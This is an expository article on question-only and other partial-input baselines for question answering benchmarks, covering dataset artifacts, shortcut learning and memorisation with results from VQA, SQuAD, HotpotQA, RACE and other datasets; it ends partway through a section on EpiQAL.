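# Question-only baselines and shortcut learning in question answering

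## What a question-only baseline tests

Many question answering benchmarks pair each question with a source that holds the answer, such as a passage, table, image or video. People commonly treat the share of questions a model answers correctly as a measure of how well it reads passages or interprets images. A question-only baseline tests that assumption by giving a model the questions without the source and counting how many it still answers correctly. If it answers many correctly, the benchmark does not force a model to use the source, so a model given the source may also score well without making much use of it.

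### Question, source and answer

*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) describes a reading comprehension example as a triple of question, passage and answer, where the model must produce the answer from the question and passage. Visual and table question answering replace the passage with an image or a table. In most of these datasets, the person who wrote the question could see the source and already knew the answer. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of the field, calls these probing questions, in contrast to the information-seeking questions that people type into a search engine. Probing questions are convenient to collect, but a writer who is looking at the source can easily leak information from it into the question.

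How much a model has left to work with when the source is removed depends on the dataset's answer format. In the span format, the model marks a stretch of words in the passage. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write over 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight each answer in the text. One paragraph includes the statement that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the correct span for the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity". Without the passage, a span-picking model has no text to choose from, so whoever runs the baseline has to supply a stand-in.

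A cloze question is a sentence with a gap for the model to fill. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) made about a million of them by deleting one name or other entity at a time from the bullet-point summaries that CNN and the Daily Mail attach to their articles. In *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) gathered nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, from English examinations for Chinese school students. A question-only baseline for multiple choice removes the passage but keeps the options, which can themselves contain clues to the answer.

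Early visual question answering models chose from a fixed list of answers. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected free-form questions about photographs, but their models chose every answer from the 1,000 most common in the training data, which covered about 83% of all the answers people gave. The task then becomes classifying questions into 1,000 categories, and a model can learn which answers occur most often.

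### The baselines and the chance level

A partial-input baseline is a model tested, and sometimes also trained, on only part of each example to measure how well it performs with that part alone. A question-only baseline is a partial-input baseline that receives the question and any answer options but not the source. Its score, called blind accuracy, is the share of questions it answers correctly without the source.

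Other versions remove different parts of the input. A passage-only baseline gets the passage without the question. In the CNN data of Hermann and colleagues, such a baseline can choose the most frequently mentioned entity and be correct 30.5% of the time, even though an article mentions about 26 entities on average. A choices-only baseline gets only the options of a multiple-choice item.

All of these scores need to be compared with what a system could score without reading the question. Chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options. When the number of options varies, *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) takes the average of one divided by the number of options. It also reports a score of about 28% for always picking the option that was most often correct in training. With 1,000 possible answers, random guessing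 scores close to zero, so a constant answer is a better comparison. In *VQA*, answering "yes" to every question scored 29.66%.

### A toy example

Suppose a dataset has 100 questions about photographs. Forty begin "What colour", thirty begin "How many" and thirty begin "Is there a". One model uses only these opening words and always gives the most common answer for that type of question. A second model uses the picture every time but makes many mistakes. The numbers below are invented.

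| Opening words | Questions | Commonest answer | Correct by the rule | Correct by using the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour | 40 | white | 18 | 24 |
| How many | 30 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Is there a | 30 | yes | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 54 | 54 |

A rule that ignores the pictures and a model that uses them both score 54%, so the overall score cannot distinguish them. Splitting the score by question type does not help much either, since the rule beats the model on two of the three types. Removing the pictures does help, because the rule still scores 54% without them.

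A new set of questions can also distinguish the rule from a model that uses the picture. Suppose another hundred questions have the same opening words, but the answers are spread evenly over eight colours and five numbers, and half the "Is there a" questions have the answer "no". The rule would then get 5 colour questions, 6 number questions and 15 "Is there a" questions right, a total of 26. The model that uses the picture should still score near 54.

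The lopsided answers in the original hundred are an artifact, a pattern left by the way the dataset was made that predicts the answer without being part of the intended task. The rule that exploits them is a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world ones. Most writers now use this definition.

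Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network trained on them classifies new pictures with the same layout very well, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes are moved, because it learned location and ignored shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would all have passed the original test, and nothing in the training pictures shows which rule was intended. Geirhos and colleagues conclude more generally that a test set drawn from the same distribution as the training set cannot distinguish such rules. Most benchmarks have this weakness because they split one pool of examples at random into training and test sets.

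### Three ways to be right without the source

A model can answer correctly without the source by exploiting an artifact of the dataset, drawing on general knowledge, or remembering the test item. Blind accuracy counts correct answers from all three. Anyone interpreting the score needs to distinguish them because they have different consequences.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out that artifacts are hard to see by eye because they show up only across a whole dataset, while people inspect examples one at a time. For example, a person checking the question "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" would find nothing wrong with it. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) explains that the people who wrote the questions were looking at the images, and they asked about clock towers when there was one to ask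 about. As a result, questions that begin "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time.

A comparison in *VQA* shows how far a question-only baseline can go beyond ordinary common sense. Agrawal and colleagues asked people to answer the questions without the images, and they scored 40.81%, against 83.30% with the images. A neural network trained on only the questions and answers scored 50.39%. Part of its lead may come from the marking, which compares answers word for word and so penalises someone who writes "joyful" where others wrote "happy". But that cannot explain its lead on yes/no questions, where people scored 67.60%, the network 78.41%, and a rule that always answers "yes" 70.81%. (The human and machine figures come from slightly different portions of the test data.) The people had ordinary knowledge of the world, but they had not seen how the answers in this dataset were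 distributed. Accuracy gained from that distribution is of little use outside the dataset, and it is mainly up to the dataset's builders to fix the problem.

A reader can also answer some questions from general knowledge. Someone who learned in school what makes rain fall doesn't need the SQuAD paragraph to answer that question. One sample question in RACE is where the first postage stamp was made, with England and America among the options, and a reader who knows about the Penny Black can answer it without the story. Another question about the same story, on what the character Alice knew about the signs on an envelope, does require reading it. A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts that it stored in its weights during training and can recall without the source.

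Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the score is for. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, allow that background knowledge about the world may be a legitimate part of understanding language, and object more to learned statistical irregularities. Hermann and colleagues wanted to test reading alone. They noticed that a simple word-frequency model would fill the gap in "helps you beat breast X" with "cancer" whatever the article said, so they replaced every entity with an arbitrary marker and reshuffled the markers each time a model saw the example. They also remarked that a real product would benefit from using every available clue. Some researchers use the same procedure to measure knowledge. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) gives models only the questions and answer choices from eleven benchmarks and uses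 the results to estimate what the weights contain. The score is most likely to mislead someone who wants a model to work from documents it has never seen, such as a company's contracts, because general knowledge will not supply what those contain and may contradict them.

Memorising the test item is the narrowest of these routes. Benchmarks circulate on the internet, so a model may have seen the question and its answer during training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as retrieving a previously seen sequence almost word for word, which typically works only when the wording has changed little, and distinguishes it from more flexible recall. A score based on memorised items does not predict performance even on new questions of the same kind. Replacing the test items with new questions would fix this problem, but rebalancing the answers would not.

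It is hard to tell from scores alone whether a model knew a fact or remembered the test item. *LastingBench* (2025) found that strong models given no context still matched the reference answer exactly on 35% of questions in 2WikiMQA and 41% in HotpotQA, both multi-step benchmarks, and took this as strong evidence that the models had memorised parts of the datasets. But a model that had learned the underlying facts elsewhere could also answer some of those questions. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) separates out lucky guesses more carefully, by sorting the correct blind answers into yes/no questions, other two-way choices and everything else. It estimates that luck on the two-way questions accounts for about 3% of the test set. It labels the remaining correct answers memorisation, a category that again mixes known facts with remembered test items.

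Artifacts are somewhat easier to isolate. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a model on the non-visual part of some test questions and scoring it on the others, then rotating until every question has been scored. Any improvement from this training points to a regularity in the dataset, including ones that a blind test of a finished model would miss.

### From pictures to passages

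Question-only baselines began in image question answering. In May 2015, Ren, Kiros and Zemel trained what they called "blind" models on questions alone (*Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*). On DAQUAR, a small dataset of indoor scenes, giving the most common answer for each question type scored 18.2%, the better blind model scored 32.7%, and their best model with images scored 36.9%. They generated a second dataset from image captions and removed many overly common answers. On that dataset, images made a much larger difference, raising the score from 37.5% for the best blind model to 57.8%. The gap evidently depended on the data as well as the models.

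*VQA* appeared the same month and reported several baselines much like those in the toy example. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%, and giving the most common answer for each question type scored 37.54%. A question-only network scored 50.39%, even though the collectors had told their question writers to ask only things that required the image. Adding the image to the same network raised the score to 57.75%. Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern a year later, with a language-only model scoring 48.21% and three full models scoring between 54% and 60%. They warned that regularities in language could give a false impression of progress in understanding images.

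In 2018 researchers applied the idea to natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The premise serves as the source. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, the best-known dataset, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. They traced the result to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. When asked for a false sentence, workers often used a negation such as "nobody" or "no". To write a true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal", for example. The example in the workers' instructions may have caused some of these habits.

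Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets at about the same time, and on six of them the hypothesis-only model did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. They say they were partly inspired by an earlier result on the Story Cloze task, in which a model chooses the better of two endings to a four-sentence story. Roy Schwartz and colleagues had achieved the best score at the time with a classifier that didn't use the story and relied mainly on the writing style of the endings.

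Kaushik and Lipton applied the test to reading comprehension later in 2018 and reported that question-only and passage-only models often did surprisingly well. Part of their criticism was that, for many datasets, neither the people who released them nor the people who built models for them had reported how well a model could do while ignoring the question or the passage. Two years later, Geirhos and colleagues recommended strong baselines of this kind for machine learning in general. One of their examples was a model that answers questions about a film without seeing it.

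The check has since become common among benchmark builders. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of memory for long first-person video, gave a language model 1,017 four-option questions with no video, sound or transcript. The model scored 23.8%, just under the 25% expected by chance. Other recent results are less reassuring. In *HumanVQA* (2026), the models score 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it.

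## Training a baseline on part of the input

Feng and colleagues give the standard procedure for a partial-input baseline. The auditor chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. The reference answers and the scoring rule stay the same, so the auditor can compare the result with the score of a model trained and tested on the whole input.

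Training lets the baseline pick up artifacts, which only show over many examples. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports that people who answered questions from DAQUAR, the small dataset of indoor scenes, without seeing the images got 7.86% right. A network trained on the questions alone got 17.15%, not far below the 19.43% of the best model that also had the images.

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2015 to 2021. They used models that learned mostly from each benchmark's own training set and were far weaker than current ones, so the scores apply to an earlier generation of systems.

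### Choosing what to keep and removing the rest

An auditor chooses which part of the input to keep based on the suspected flaw. Besides question-only and passage-only versions, an auditor can keep a single sentence or paragraph to test how much of the source a model needs. Running several versions can show which part of the input gives away answers. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a network on the VQA images without the questions, and it scored 28.13%, slightly less than always answering "yes" would. Their question-only network did far better, so the clues were in the questions.

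The simplest way to withhold the source is to delete it. Agrawal and colleagues' network has separate channels for the image and the question, and a classifier that combines them, so they could drop the image channel and train the rest. This leaves no trace of the source, but it changes the model, and some reading comprehension models cannot run without a passage. In *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021) had to use the text "This is a sentence." in place of a blank passage.

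Another way to train such a baseline is to shuffle one part of the input between examples. For their passage-only baselines, Kaushik and Lipton gave each passage a random question from elsewhere in the dataset and kept the original answer. The model's architecture stays the same and it still receives a normal-looking question, but the question no longer helps. Shuffling passages works less well when the model has to choose its answer from the passage, because the new passage will usually not contain the correct answer.

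For those datasets, Kaushik and Lipton replaced the passage with random words and placed the candidate answers at random positions among them. The SQuAD paragraph on rain might become a string of unrelated words with "gravity" somewhere in the middle. The model can still select the right answer, but the surrounding text provides no evidence for it. However, a model may do badly on such text simply because it looks nothing like ordinary language.

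### Retraining or testing a finished model

Testing a model already trained on complete examples takes less time than training a new baseline on part of the input, but it measures something different. The retrained baseline estimates how many answers a model could learn to find from the remaining input, which is mainly a property of the dataset. Testing the existing model on reduced inputs measures how that model behaves when part of its input is missing. If its score drops sharply, the model may have depended on the missing part, or the reduced inputs may be too different from its training data.

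An experiment by Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, shows how far the two can differ. They worked with HotpotQA, in which each question comes with two paragraphs that a reader is supposed to combine and eight irrelevant ones, called distractors. Their model read every paragraph separately, so it could not combine any. It still scored 67.08 F1. (F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, so that "New York" scores 80 out of 100 when the reference answer is "New York City".)

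Min and colleagues then replaced the distractors with paragraphs selected to fool this model, and its score fell to 46.84. When they retrained the model on examples with the same kind of distractors, it scored 60.10, still reading one paragraph at a time. About two thirds of the drop had come from the change in the data, which the model could learn to handle without any new ability. The initial drop was therefore not enough to conclude that the new distractors forced models to combine paragraphs.

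A high score also means different things in the two tests. A finished model that still answers correctly without the source does not need it for those questions. The same score from a retrained question-only baseline shows that the clues exist, but not whether a model trained on the full input uses them.

### Question-only networks for images

Visual question answering provided the first large set of retrained question-only scores. Agrawal and colleagues broke theirs down by type of answer:

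| Answer type | Question only | Question and image |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.41% | 80.50% |
| Number | 34.68% | 36.77% |
| Other | 30.03% | 43.08% |
| All | 50.39% | 57.75% |

The network given the image scored about two points higher than the network without it on yes/no and counting questions, and thirteen points higher on all other questions.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a simpler model whose only input was which common words a question contained and which words it began with. It scored 48.09%, only about two points below the network that processed the words in order. Adding the image to this simpler model lowered its score on counting questions from 36.70% to 33.67%.

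Goyal and colleagues found some of the regularities behind such scores. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. In their tests, a similar network that also received the image scored about six points higher than the question-only network, and the strongest full model scored twelve points higher. A question-only score close to the full model's can therefore mean either that the rest of the input is unnecessary or that the full model uses it poorly.

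### Five reading comprehension benchmarks

Kaushik and Lipton tested three existing models on five reading comprehension datasets. The key-value memory network stores a passage as entries and looks up the ones that match the question. Kaushik and Lipton's version repeats this lookup three times. The Gated Attention Reader processes the passage several times, refining its representation of each word, and then assigns a probability to each candidate answer. QANet selects a span of the passage as its answer, and a combination of several QANets topped the SQuAD leaderboard when Kaushik and Lipton published.

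Their main results are below. The guessing column gives the approximate score for choosing at random among the possible answers.

| Dataset | Model | Guessing | Question only | Passage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI task 18 | Memory network | 50% | 91% | 53% | 93% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 10% | 55.7% | 36.0% | 52.5% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 10% | 56.9% | 30.1% | 55.2% |
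| Children's Book Test, names | Gated Attention Reader | 10% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 74.9% |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | Gated Attention Reader | 10% | 54.0% | 36.7% | 70.7% |
| Who-did-What | Gated Attention Reader | 32% | 41.8% | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| CNN | Gated Attention Reader | 4% | 25.6% | 38.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | – | 4.0 | 14.8 | 79.1 |

bAbI is a set of twenty artificial tasks. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, generated its stories with a small simulated world and a vocabulary of about 150 words. Task 18 is about size. A story might state that the football fits in the suitcase and that the box is smaller than the football, and then ask "Will the box fit in the suitcase?" A reader is supposed to link the two facts. The memory network got 91% without any facts and 93% with them.

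The yes/no format cannot explain this on its own, because the same network scored only 50% and 48% from the question alone on two other yes/no tasks. Kaushik and Lipton don't give a cause, but objects in the simulation have a size property. If a cupboard is bigger than a box in every story, a model can learn the answer for each pair of objects without reading the story.

In bAbI, passages revealed even more about the answers than questions did. The network still scored above 50% on fourteen of the twenty tasks when each passage was paired with a random question. It scored 100% on task 20, which asks about the characters' motives. In that task's stories, hungry people go to the kitchen, so the passage leaves few possible questions. On task 3, which requires linking three facts, the passage-only network scored 60% and the full network 39%. A competent model should not do worse with more information,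 so the full network had failed to learn this task.

The same problem affects the table's most striking result, that the question alone beat the full input on verbs and prepositions in the Children's Book Test. Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) built this dataset in *The Goldilocks Principle* from 21-sentence passages in children's books. They deleted a word from the last sentence, which became the question, and offered ten candidates of the same word class. They had already published some question-only scores. Given only the last sentence, their recurrent language model chose the right verb 81.3% of the time and the right preposition 80.2% of the time. When it was also given the preceding twenty sentences, it scored 81.8% on verbs and 79.1% on prepositions.

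Kaushik and Lipton's full model therefore scored more than twenty points below a model that had never seen the story. Adding the story seems to have hurt its performance, as it did for one of Hill and colleagues' simpler models, whose score on verbs dropped from 61.4% to 42.1%. The comparison is weak evidence about how much a good reader would gain from the story. The language model's scores are better evidence that predicting verbs and prepositions hardly requires the story.

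People who saw only the last sentence chose the right name 52.0% of the time, compared with 81.6% for people who also saw the story. The Gated Attention Reader improved by a similar amount, from 50.6% with the last sentence alone to 74.9% with the story. Kaushik and Lipton noted that even 50.6% was better than 16 of the 19 results that Hill and colleagues had listed for names. Only Hill and colleagues' best memory network and the two groups of people had done better. A newer model could therefore appear to be an advance in reading comprehension even if it didn't use the story.

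Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to stop models from answering the questions in their Who-did-What dataset without the passage. They made each question by deleting a person's name from the first sentence of a news article, and used a different article about the same events as the passage. They then discarded about half of the questions to bring four simple strategies down to the 32% accuracy expected from guessing. One of these strategies used a language model to pick the likeliest name for the gap, which is already a kind of question-only baseline. The Gated Attention Reader still scored 41.8% from the question alone, and 50.0% with a larger training set that Onishi and colleagues had filtered less strictly. The filter had left clues that a trained network could find but the simple strategies could not.

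Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the networks had memorised facts about particular people, because this dataset keeps their real names. One sample question is about a Bulgarian striker who may leave Tottenham, and the options are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov. A model that has learned Berbatov's nationality can answer without the article. In the CNN data, where Hermann and colleagues had replaced every name with an arbitrary marker, the full model scored almost 40 points higher than the better partial model. Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-gap datasets they tested, though its question-only score was still well above the roughly 4% expected from guessing among 26 entities.

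### Why the question-only score on SQuAD is so low

Kaushik and Lipton praised SQuAD as unusually well designed because QANet fell from 79.1 F1 to 4.0 without the passage. They attributed the fall to span selection, which forces a model to consider the passage. If they are right, the 4.0 is a poor measure of how well the answers can be guessed from the questions alone.

QANet answers by marking where a span starts and ends, so Kaushik and Lipton gave it a text containing the answers to all the questions about a paragraph, placed in random order among random words. The model had to work out where the answers started and ended before it could pick one, and that difficulty is unrelated to whether the question contains a clue. If a paragraph had five questions with different answers, a model that could recognise the five answers and picked one at random would be right about 20% of the time. QANet's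 score of 4.0 suggests that it could not locate the answers in the artificial text, so any clues in the questions had little chance to affect the score.

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tests how much the format matters. Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA, normally a span dataset, into multiple choice by adding nine random names and other entities from the paragraphs to each correct answer. They then trained a model that compared the question with each option but had no access to the paragraphs. It scored 68.01% by using clues in the questions, where guessing would score 10%. Two models with access to the paragraphs scored 70.01% and 68.75%.

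Multiple choice can instead inflate a baseline's score. If a question asks for a city and most of the random options are people and films, a model can eliminate nearly all of them. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that better options would have been harder. When they added more random options, every model's score fell, but the model without the paragraphs still did about as well as the others.

The problem also appeared outside the converted data, in WikiHop, which was multiple choice from the beginning. The same question-only model scored 59.70% on it, while three published systems that were given the documents scored between 56.00% and 64.80%. In one WikiHop question about a person's employer, only one of the options was an organisation.

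Chen and Durrett advised researchers to train on spans where possible and had some evidence that this helped. A model trained to select spans from HotpotQA scored 76.01% when restricted to the ten options, six points more than the same design trained on the options directly. Span selection seems to be good training for using a passage, but it spoils the question-only test. For an audit, converting the questions to multiple choice with options of a matching type would be more informative.

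### A model that kept 65% of its SQuAD score

A later result appears to contradict Kaushik and Lipton. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) tested BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, after further training on SQuAD. It scored 75.6 F1 with the questions intact. When they deleted every word of the questions but kept the passages, it scored 49.5, or 65% of the original. The comparable figure for QANet is its passage-only score of 14.8, which was 19% of its full score.

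Most of the difference comes from the version of SQuAD. Kaushik and Lipton used the original, in which every question has an answer in its paragraph. Sen and Saffari used SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* by adding more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not. A model gets full marks on these questions for abstaining and zero for any other response. Sen and Saffari tested on the development set, where 5,945 of the 11,873 questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would score 50.1.

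BERT's score of 49.5 without the questions is slightly less than that. A model that predicts "no answer" whenever the question is empty, which is a reasonable output, would score almost exactly the same. The scores for partly deleted questions also fit this explanation. BERT scored 22.8 when it was given only the first word of each question, and more than twice that when it was given none. Sen and Saffari attribute the increase mainly to success on the unanswerable questions. The 65% is therefore not evidence that BERT could find answers without the question.

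The two experiments also differ in training, since Kaushik and Lipton trained their baselines on corrupted data, whereas Sen and Saffari tested a model trained only on complete questions. The two scores would therefore measure different things even without the unanswerable questions.

Sen and Saffari ran the same test on four other datasets, where models without questions kept between 22% and 61% of their scores. They had converted all the datasets to the SQuAD 2.0 format and included unanswerable questions, so the fair comparison for each figure is again the score for always abstaining.

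A question-only baseline can try to predict which questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, because the dataset lets models abstain. Sen and Saffari found that negation was a strong clue, since 85% of the training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable. The workers who wrote the unanswerable questions evidently often did so by inserting a negation.

### Keeping one sentence or one paragraph

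A model may need the source but use much less of it than the benchmark's designers intended. Kaushik and Lipton tested this on the Children's Book Test by giving a memory network the question and only the last of the twenty story sentences. Compared with using the whole story, accuracy barely changed on names (22.6% to 22.8%) and rose on prepositions (34.1% to 37.9%), but fell by about four points on verbs and from 31.6% to 24.8% on nouns. They concluded that for some models the last sentence is enough for comparable accuracy. But the Gated Attention Reader scored 74.9% on names with the full story, so the result mostly shows that this memory network was bad at using long passages.

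Sen and Saffari also shuffled the sentences in each passage and found that their trained models relied less on sentence order than one might expect. The SQuAD 2.0 model's score fell only from 75.6 to 70.5. The score of the TriviaQA model, which had much longer passages to search, fell from 58.7 to 38.7.

The most thorough work of this kind looks at questions that are supposed to require "multi-hop" reasoning, which means combining facts from different places. One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it.

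Min and colleagues' model took advantage of such questions by reading each paragraph separately with the question. It estimated how likely each paragraph was to contain no answer, then took its answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. It scored 67.08 F1, close to the best published score at the time, which was 69.76 and came from systems that could in principle combine paragraphs.

People could do the same. Min and colleagues took 200 questions of the bonobo type and withheld one of the two necessary paragraphs, leaving the one with the answer. Graduate students scored 82.06 F1, compared with 87.37 for another group who had all ten paragraphs. This is good evidence that the weakness was in the dataset and not just in one model.

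They then went through 100 of these questions by hand to find out why one paragraph was enough:

| What the question required | Share |
|---|---|
| Combining two paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors were too weak | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question was redundant | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question was simple to begin with | 8% |
| Unclear, because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

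Better distractors could fix the bonobo question, where the distractors are weak, but they would not fix a redundant question. For example, one question asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company has a single founder, so the description is unnecessary. HotpotQA also has questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first. The model scored close to chance on the comparisons that needed both paragraphs.

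The model's score fell to 38.40 when it had to search all of Wikipedia, but much of that drop came from a retrieval step that failed to find the right paragraphs. When Min and colleagues added the two intended paragraphs to 500 retrieved ones, the score rose to 53.12. Even with hundreds of distractors, the model could answer many questions without combining information from different paragraphs.

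Chen and Durrett reached a similar conclusion with a model that scored each sentence separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of WikiHop questions, compared with about 5% and 7% for a random choice. On SQuAD, where most questions do not require combining facts, it reached 88.0%. One HotpotQA question asks in what city a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. One sentence in the text describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, and the shared words are enough to find it. Locating the right sentence is usually easier than extracting the answer from it, so these figures are a rough upper estimate of how many questions can be answered from one sentence.

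### Irrelevant passages in numerical questions

Al-Negheimish and colleagues later tested models that other researchers had built for DROP, a benchmark whose questions often require counting, arithmetic or comparing numbers in a passage. They did not retrain the models on reduced inputs. They gave each model the original questions with a random passage from the dataset, with the dummy sentence, or with the same irrelevant passage every time. The models still scored between about 10 and 17 F1, compared with 46 to 80 on the same questions with the right passages.

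Most of the answers that stayed correct were to comparison questions, such as "which group is larger: households or people?", where the question contains both possible answers. A model that picked one at random would keep about half of the answers it had got right. NAQANet, the weakest of the models built for DROP, kept 95–98% of them with the wrong passage. With the right passage, it had answered 635 of the 998 comparison questions correctly, or 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It apparently chose its answers from the wording of the question, whichever passage it was given.

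NeRd, a stronger model that writes a small program to compute each answer, kept about 72%. NumNet+, which scored best on the numerical questions overall, kept only 16–28%. Choosing randomly between the two named options would give more than this, so the unfamiliar passages must have disrupted its answers. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that its design may be responsible, because it builds a network of the numbers in the passage and uses it to reason. Although NumNet+ responded to the passage, a version retrained on the questions alone might still have learned to answer many of the comparisons.

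## Withholding the source from a large pretrained model

A large language model can attempt a benchmark without training on it, because it has already learned from a huge amount of text. An auditor only has to prompt it with the question and leave out the passage or image.

A large pretrained model stores much more knowledge in its parameters than the networks Kaushik and Lipton trained, and it is more likely to have been trained on the test itself. But it may not have been trained on the benchmark's training examples, in which case it will miss regularities that a baseline trained on them would find. A prompted model can therefore score well on a benchmark with few artifacts and badly on one with many.

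### Running the test

The auditor asks the model the same questions with and without the source. The prompt may or may not state that the source is missing. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) told their models, "The source passage is not provided; answer as best you can." In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) used each benchmark's usual prompt, which asked for an answer based on an image, but left out the image.

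The auditor also has to decide how to handle refusals. If a model knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and has to answer all of them, it will guess about 17 of the other 70 correctly and score about 47%. If it may decline and the auditor marks refusals as wrong, it could score only 30%. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* avoids this problem with a prompt that forbids refusals and tells models to pick at random between yes and no. Eltahir and colleagues restricted the models they ran themselves to producing answers in the right form. *EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead let models select no option and counted an empty answer as wrong.

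Many current models can reason at length before answering, and the auditor can usually set how much they reason. Eltahir and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible. Asadi and colleagues set OpenAI's model to high effort with images but medium effort without them, because at high effort it sometimes looped until it reached the length limit. They found no significant difference in accuracy on the datasets where they compared the two settings. Without such a check, lower effort in the run without images could make the images look more important than they are.

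Answers also vary from run to run. Wei and colleagues ran fourteen models three times with the full input, and accuracy typically varied by less than one percentage point. A small number of questions often adds more uncertainty. Eltahir and colleagues used 380 questions from RACE, so a blind accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

### RACE and QuALITY without their passages

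Eltahir and colleagues tested eleven models on RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students. Without the passages, the models lost 43% of their accuracy on average. Results for six of the models are below.

| Model | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 53.4% |
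| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6% | 47.1% |

A model guessing at random without the passage would score 25%, so the largest loss we could expect is about 72%. The models lost much less than that.

With the passages, the two newest Gemini models score almost the same and close to the maximum, so the newer model's advantage shows only without them, where it leads by eleven points. It may know more, be better at judging which option is plausible, or remember more of RACE, which has been public since 2017. Whatever the reason, blind accuracy measured on one generation of models may underestimate that of the next.

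QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles. Eltahir and colleagues first asked three models to answer 3,972 of its questions without the articles. At least two models were right on 49.7% of the questions, where random guessing would give 15.6%. All three were right on 28.8%, where guessing would give less than 2%.

They then discarded the questions that at least two models had answered correctly. On the remaining questions, the eight models not used for filtering lost 56% of their accuracy without the articles. That figure covers only the harder half of QuALITY, so it is not evidence that QuALITY depends on its passages more than RACE does. Comparing the share of questions the filter removes is fairer, because Eltahir and colleagues ran it on both datasets. It would have removed 64.4% of RACE.

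The filter also left some questions that models could answer without the articles. A 56% loss implies that the eight models still averaged about 34% without them, against a chance level of 25%. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 33%.

An older filter on an image benchmark shows the same weakness. MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about images, excludes questions that text-only models could answer and increases the number of options to ten. In Eltahir and colleagues' tests, nine newer models still scored between 22% and 33% without the images, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Without the visual input, the models lost 35% of their accuracy on MMMU-Pro and 34% on Video-MME, a video benchmark.

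### A test that allowed empty answers

EpiQAL consists of multiple-choice questions about research articles on tropical diseases. One part covers facts stated in the article, and another covers inferences that combine several findings. A third part covers the article's conclusions, with the Discussion section where they appear withheld. A response counts as correct only if it selects exactly the right set of options. The table gives averages over the fourteen models that Wei and colleagues tested both with and without the article.

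| Part | With article | Without article | Picking one option at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | 78% | 12% | 31% |
| Inferences | 53% | 37% | 21% |
| Conclusions | 50% | 24% | 22% |

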